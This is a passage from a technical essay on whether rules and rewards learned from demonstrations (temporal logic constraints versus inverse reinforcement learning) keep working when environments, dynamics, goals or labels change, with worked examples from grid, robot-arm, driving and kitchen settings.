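Agent-C's perfect compliance also applies only to the rules as translated. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. The formal rule that Kamath and colleagues print as an example requires a successful search by email before the agent looks up an order. Taken alone, this rule would block the order lookup for a customer who gave a name and postcode. A reviewer who imagined only a customer giving an email could easily approve it. The gap would be much easier to notice in a trace where the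 agent correctly identified someone by name and postcode and the system then blocked the lookup.

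## Whether learned rules hold up when conditions change

The last premise in the case for rules is that a rule learned in one setting still works in another. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues support this premise with an example of a learned reward that fails after a small change to a grid.

### A missing charging tile

The robot in this grid has to reach a recharge tile without touching lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to demonstrations, using three yes-or-no features: whether the robot is on lava, on a recharge tile, or wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that maximises the learned reward avoids the lava and recharges. When they removed one recharge tile and changed nothing else, the best route under the same reward crossed lava, although a safe route to another tile still existed.

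A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose recharging gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, and touching lava gives a reward of -3. One recharge tile is three steps away. Another is four steps away if the robot crosses lava at step 2, or eight steps away by a safe path.

| Route | Return with γ = 0.69 | Return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| near tile, 3 steps | 3.29 | 7.29 |
| far tile through lava, 4 steps | 2.27 − 1.43 = 0.84 | 6.56 − 2.43 = 4.13 |
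| far tile by the safe path, 8 steps | 0.51 | 4.30 |

While the near tile exists, the robot gains nothing by going near the lava. Without that tile, the lava route is worth 0.84 and the safe route 0.51, so the robot takes the lava route. The penalty is the same as before, but four extra steps of discounting remove more than three quarters of the value of recharging. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the robot choose the safe route in this grid, but not in one where that route takes 12 steps and returns only 2.82. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues accept that a better discount factor may exist for each grid, but they object that someone would have to find it by hand.

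A lava penalty above 10 would work on every layout, because the lava always comes before the recharge. But a robot that always takes the best route behaves identically in the original grid whether the penalty is 3 or 30, so its behaviour there is not enough to determine which penalty is right. A rule that bans lava avoids this problem because it has no penalty size to estimate.

This example illustrates such failures but doesn't measure how often they occur, and it uses only one grid and one discount factor. It also doesn't compare a learned reward with a learned rule, because the researchers had programmed "recharge and avoid lava" into the robot by hand, and the robot learned only the rule about drying off. If no demonstration touches lava, the maximum-entropy model fits best with an unlimited lava penalty, so the size of any finite penalty depends partly on when training stopped.

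The reward can also work better than the rule in a new layout. If every remaining recharge tile lies behind lava, no run satisfies the rule, so all runs score 0 and the rule gives the robot no reason to cross one lava tile rather than five.

### Larger workspaces, wavy surfaces and tilted holes

Cho and colleagues tested whether constraints learned by ILCL, which alternates between learning a temporal formula and learning a policy, hold up in new environments. They trained new policies there, reusing only the constraints from the training environments and the known task reward.

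| Task | Training | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Two navigation tasks | runs of 25 steps | workspace 1.5 times larger, regions differing in number, size and position, runs of 50 steps |
| Wiping | random start and goal positions | sinusoidal surfaces of different frequencies |
| Peg in a shallow hole | holes tilted by at most 10°, runs of 30 steps | holes tilted by 45° or 90° in either direction, runs of 60 steps |

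ILCL had the lowest violation rate in all four tasks. The rival methods broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL, which had a modest violation rate in wiping. Hier-AIRL learns rewards for separate stages of a task, but its roller often got stuck at the starting point and collected little reward.

ILCL itself did poorly on the peg task, breaking the constraint in 63.3% of runs. Most of these violations were small, and one bad step is enough for a run to count as a violation. Cho and colleagues also blame the policy step, which enforces the formula only through a penalty.

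Another of their measurements supports this explanation. For one learned formula per task, they collected 1,000 runs that satisfied it and checked them against the true formula. Of these runs, 1.3% broke the true formula in the first navigation task, 18.5% in the second, none in wiping and 11.2% in the peg task. If that peg formula is typical, errors in the formula explain only a small part of the 63.3%. Even if every run that broke the learned formula also broke the true one, about 59% of runs must have broken the learned formula. The learned formula therefore transferred much better than the robot's compliance with it.

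The 18.5% probably arises because the second navigation formula requires nothing of an agent that starts in red. New layouts may start more agents in red, though Cho and colleagues don't break the figure down.

Cho and colleagues also tried the peg task on a real robot arm, with holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°. The arm inserted the peg each time and kept it in contact with the hole. Each policy needed four hours of training on the real arm, within 10,000 steps. They present these trials as qualitative demonstrations and give no success rate.

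### How fair the comparison was

As in the training environments, every method received the measurements that appear in the true constraint. The reward learners also received extra measurements related to the reward, so the test was fair in the inputs it gave each method.

In other respects the comparison favoured ILCL. Cho and colleagues wrote the true constraints in the same logic that ILCL searches, and all of them depend on history. Three of the five baselines learn constraints on single states and actions, so they could not represent the true constraints. The other two had to learn the task's goal from demonstrations, while ILCL was given the reward. A better baseline would be a reward learner that is also given the task reward and has an automaton for memory, but the experiments don't include one.

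The choice of measurements also helped the formula hold up. The peg's position and angle are measured relative to the hole, so a peg entering a hole tilted by 90° can produce the same numbers as one entering a level hole. Gravity acts differently when the hole is tilted, which makes the task harder for the policy, but the formula needs no adjustment.

Chou and colleagues warn that IRL can overfit to the training environment, and propose learning a logical structure that several environments share while leaving the details of movement to each one. The rule "visit the sink, then the hatch" applies to any kitchen once someone has located both. But a reward for reaching the sink carries over in the same way, so part of the apparent advantage of rules comes from describing the task in terms that still apply after the environment changes.

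### Rewards under new dynamics

New *dynamics* means that the same action has different results, which can make a learned reward fail. In the cook example, the shaped reward was 4.5 for washing contaminated hands and −2 for serving with them, and it explained the cook's behaviour as well as the true reward did.

Suppose the tap runs dry, so that washing leaves the hands contaminated. A machine with the shaped reward can keep repeating the washing action and earn 4.5 at every step, which with γ = 0.9 gives a discounted total of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. Under the true reward it would earn nothing. The shaping would have been harmless if the bonus depended on reaching the state "hands clean", but the learner attached it to the action of washing, which cleans the hands only when the tap works.

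The hygiene rule can fail in the same kitchen if the proposition "wash" means rubbing one's hands under the tap, because a machine can satisfy the rule at the dry tap and then serve with dirty hands. The rule still works if "wash" means that the hands have become clean.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out how much a reward learner must know to avoid such failures. They defined IRL as *generalising* to new conditions if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same behaviour there. They considered demonstrators with maximum-entropy randomness, among others, and allowed any small change in the dynamics and any change in the limits on the demonstrator. IRL then generalises if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere. To prove this, they constructed two sets of dynamics, both close to the original, in which only the true reward,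 up to an added constant, predicts the right behaviour in both.

Demonstrations from one environment never determine that much if any reward is possible, because shaping leaves a free number for each state. The learner therefore needs a restricted class of rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test for whether the restriction is strong enough:

$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi$$

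The columns of Φ are the features the reward may use, and the columns of Ξ are the shaping terms and the costs of the known constraints. Equality means that no combination of shaping and constraint costs can look like a reward built from the features.

In their grid of 36 cells, the class with rewards only on the 20 edge cells passes this test. The class with rewards on all 36 cells fails, partly because a negative reward on the restricted cells can't be distinguished from the penalty for the restriction. This explains why, of the two learners that knew the restrictions, only the one limited to the edge recovered the reward almost perfectly. But running the test requires knowing the dynamics and the constraints.

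Another way to make a reward transferable is to collect demonstrations under several dynamics. Earlier theorems show that two sufficiently different dynamics are enough. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose among the available settings, which might differ in the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles.

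1. Request demonstrations in each setting in turn, until the estimate of the reward is roughly right.
2. For each setting, calculate how strongly the best behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Request the next demonstrations in the setting with the highest score, update the estimate and repeat from step 2.

When a setting gives information about only one part of the reward, its score is the information another round there would add, divided by the information already collected about that part. Suppose the learner has 10 units of information about how much the expert dislikes bumps and 0.5 about how much the expert dislikes tilting. A setting that would add 5 units about bumps scores 0.5, and one that would add 2 units about tilting scores 4, so the learner chooses the second.

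Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In other environments, some additional error may remain no matter how many demonstrations are used. In their experiments, their method transferred as well as competing methods with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. Under these assumptions, a learned reward can transfer well, so a failure after training in a single environment is weak evidence against rewards in general.

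### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's brakes

Learned constraints can also depend on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations. Suppose a car is travelling straight at a tree at 20 metres per second, and it is too late to steer around it. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver is never in this position with less than 40 metres left, so the driver's demonstrations are equally consistent with a ban on hitting trees and a ban on being too close to stop.

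In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds in general. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has crashed. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and every other state from which the car cannot be sure of avoiding a crash. A driver always avoids crashes if and only if they stay out of the tube. The two constraints therefore permit the same policies and have the same best policies, so no one can tell from safe demonstrations which constraint the driver is following.

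A standard learner recovers the tube by comparing the states that an unconstrained reward-seeker visits with the states the expert visits. In the maximum-entropy model, the reward-seeker has some chance of visiting any state, while the expert can visit any state except those in the tube. A perfect classifier therefore marks the whole tube as forbidden. This requires demonstrations that cover all the safe states, which is more realistic when the demonstrations come from many tasks.

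To check the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, one agile and one with less control over its speed and turning. They used the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues to learn a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations. Each learned constraint resembled the tube that a standard solver computed, and the less agile car had the larger tube. An agile robot's tube is hardly bigger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier work, which often used agile robots, seemed to recover the obstacle itself.

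They then analysed, but did not test, what happens when a constraint moves to another vehicle. If the new car's brakes are twice as strong, it can stop in 20 metres, but the old constraint still keeps it 40 metres from a tree. Moving a constraint from an agile car to a clumsier one does no harm, provided the clumsier car plans ahead using its own braking distance. If it checks only its current position, it will detect the tree too late to stop.

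Qadri and colleagues also claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile car makes a clumsy car too cautious. This seems wrong if the moderately agile car can do everything the clumsy one can. Any path that is safe for the clumsy car is then also safe for the more agile car, so it never enters the more agile car's tube, and the constraint doesn't rule it out.

As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids, though they leave this for future work. The set of forbidden states should then shrink towards the failure set. However, a state that any one constraint wrongly permits becomes permitted overall. If each of five constraints independently misses 2% of the failure set, the combined constraint misses nearly 10% of it.

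Rules about past events can also depend on the dynamics of the environment in which they were learned. Suppose plates travel from the kitchen to the guests on a belt that nobody can stop. The demonstrations fit both the hygiene rule and "after handling raw meat, put no plate on the belt until you have washed" equally well. In a kitchen where the belt has a stop button, the rule about the belt is stricter than necessary.

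### New goals

A constraint is most obviously useful when the goal changes. Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the constraint is separate from the reward, a designer can replace the reward and keep the constraint. In 2020, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* set out to test whether learned constraints carry over to robots with other rewards or bodies. The clearest comparison is still the grid experiments of Yue and colleagues, in which penalties tuned to one reward became too small when the reward for the goal rose, while constraints kept working.

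A reward still works better when the machine should weigh a new goal against the old rule, as when a driver speeds because a passenger is injured.

The rule itself can also change. Zoellner and colleagues' robot receives a new LTL formula after training. An automaton state d steps from acceptance has a value of γᵈ, and a state from which acceptance is impossible has a value of 0. A network predicts which propositions will hold after each short movement, and the robot picks the movement with the highest expected value.

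Suppose the robot is two steps from finishing and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A hesitant movement has an even chance of completing the next step or leaving the robot where it is, so its value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 ≈ 0.86. A bold movement completes the step 97% of the time and permanently breaks the rule the other 3%, so its value is 0.97 × 0.9 ≈ 0.87. The robot therefore chooses the bold movement, taking a 3% risk of breaking the rule in order to finish sooner, even though the formula has no exceptions. New formulas can also use only propositions chosen before training. For a forbidden region that someone names only at run time, Zoellner and colleagues add a separate correction based on satisfaction margins.

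In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) turn several rules into a reward. People supply the signal temporal logic (STL) formulas, and the demonstrations determine each formula's weight. The overall objective is the sum of the satisfaction margins, minus λ times the sum of the differences between every pair of margins. The subtraction discourages a robot from doing very well on one rule and badly on another.

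A run with margins of 2, 2 and 2 keeps all three rules and scores 6 whatever λ is. A run with margins of 5, 5 and −1 breaks the third rule and scores 9 − 12λ. With λ = 0.5 the second run scores 3, so the compliant run wins, but with λ = 0.1 it scores 7.8 and beats the compliant run. Rules added into a sum therefore have the same problem of scale as any other reward, and a designer who tuned λ on one task would have to check it again on a task where the margins can be larger.

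### Misread labels, tight thresholds and habits

A formula depends entirely on its labels, so it can fail when the surroundings look different. Suppose a camera in a new kitchen sometimes mistakes rinsing vegetables for washing hands. The automaton needs memory to express the rule, but that memory also makes errors last. After raw meat, a single false "wash" returns it to its clean state until the next raw meat, so the cook can serve with dirty hands and the log will show no violation. If the mistake happens in 1% of steps, there is about an 18% chance that it happens at least once in the 20 steps after the cook handles meat.

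A learned reward depends on the same camera, so it has the same weakness, but it can take uncertainty into account. Suppose serving with clean hands is worth 1 and serving with dirty hands is worth −10. If there is a 90% chance that the hands are clean, serving has an expected value of −0.1, and the machine should wash again. At 95%, the expected value is 0.45, and it should serve. A rule needs a definite "clean" or "not clean", so the designer has to choose a cut-off in advance.

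On the real robot arm, Cho and colleagues attached printed markers to the gripper, hole and peg so that a camera could locate them easily. Zoellner and colleagues assume that the labelling function is known. Both are reasonable ways to study rules, but these transfer tests provide little evidence about what happens when the labels are wrong.

Numerical thresholds cause a different problem, because they may be right only for the conditions in the demonstrations. A learner trained on handwashes of 18, 22 and 25 seconds might infer that a wash must last at least 18 seconds. If water comes out of the new tap half as fast, 18 seconds may not be enough to get hands clean, which is the actual requirement.

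Extra thresholds can also become harmful. For example, ILCL's peg formula includes an upper limit on tilt, requiring the peg to be tilted between 34.68° and 39.44° at some moment. The policy on the real arm acts five times a second, so a peg turning faster than about 24° per second could cross that range between two decisions. The formula would then reject a run that the true rule accepts.

When a learner mistakes a habit for a rule, the error is mostly harmless until conditions change. A cook might wash on arrival because the sink is by the door. In a kitchen with the sink down a corridor, the cook would probably stop, but a machine that had learned the habit as a rule would make the trip every time. Demonstrations from both kitchens would help, because the cook would drop the habit in one of them but follow the hygiene rule in both. Villin and colleagues use the same remedy for rewards.

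### Situations the rule never mentions

A formula permits whatever it doesn't forbid. If the new menu includes raw eggs and the labelling function has no category for them, handling eggs counts as an idle step, and the cook may serve immediately afterwards. A reward based on the same four events has the same gap. A reward for keeping guests healthy would cover eggs if the machine can predict that they may make someone ill. A rule against making guests ill would cover them too, but the demonstrations would need to include records of how the guests felt afterwards.

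Neural network constraints have no such clear default. The network gives every unfamiliar state a score, and how permissive or strict that score is may be arbitrary. Some methods penalise unfamiliar states, which is safer at first but means the machine tends to avoid any new kitchen.

The opposite problem arises when a rule depends on something that no longer exists. Cooks in a mobile kitchen with no sink might change gloves after handling meat. The hygiene rule would still forbid them from serving for the rest of the run. The original cook washed to keep the food clean and would probably accept the gloves, but the formula includes only the washing.
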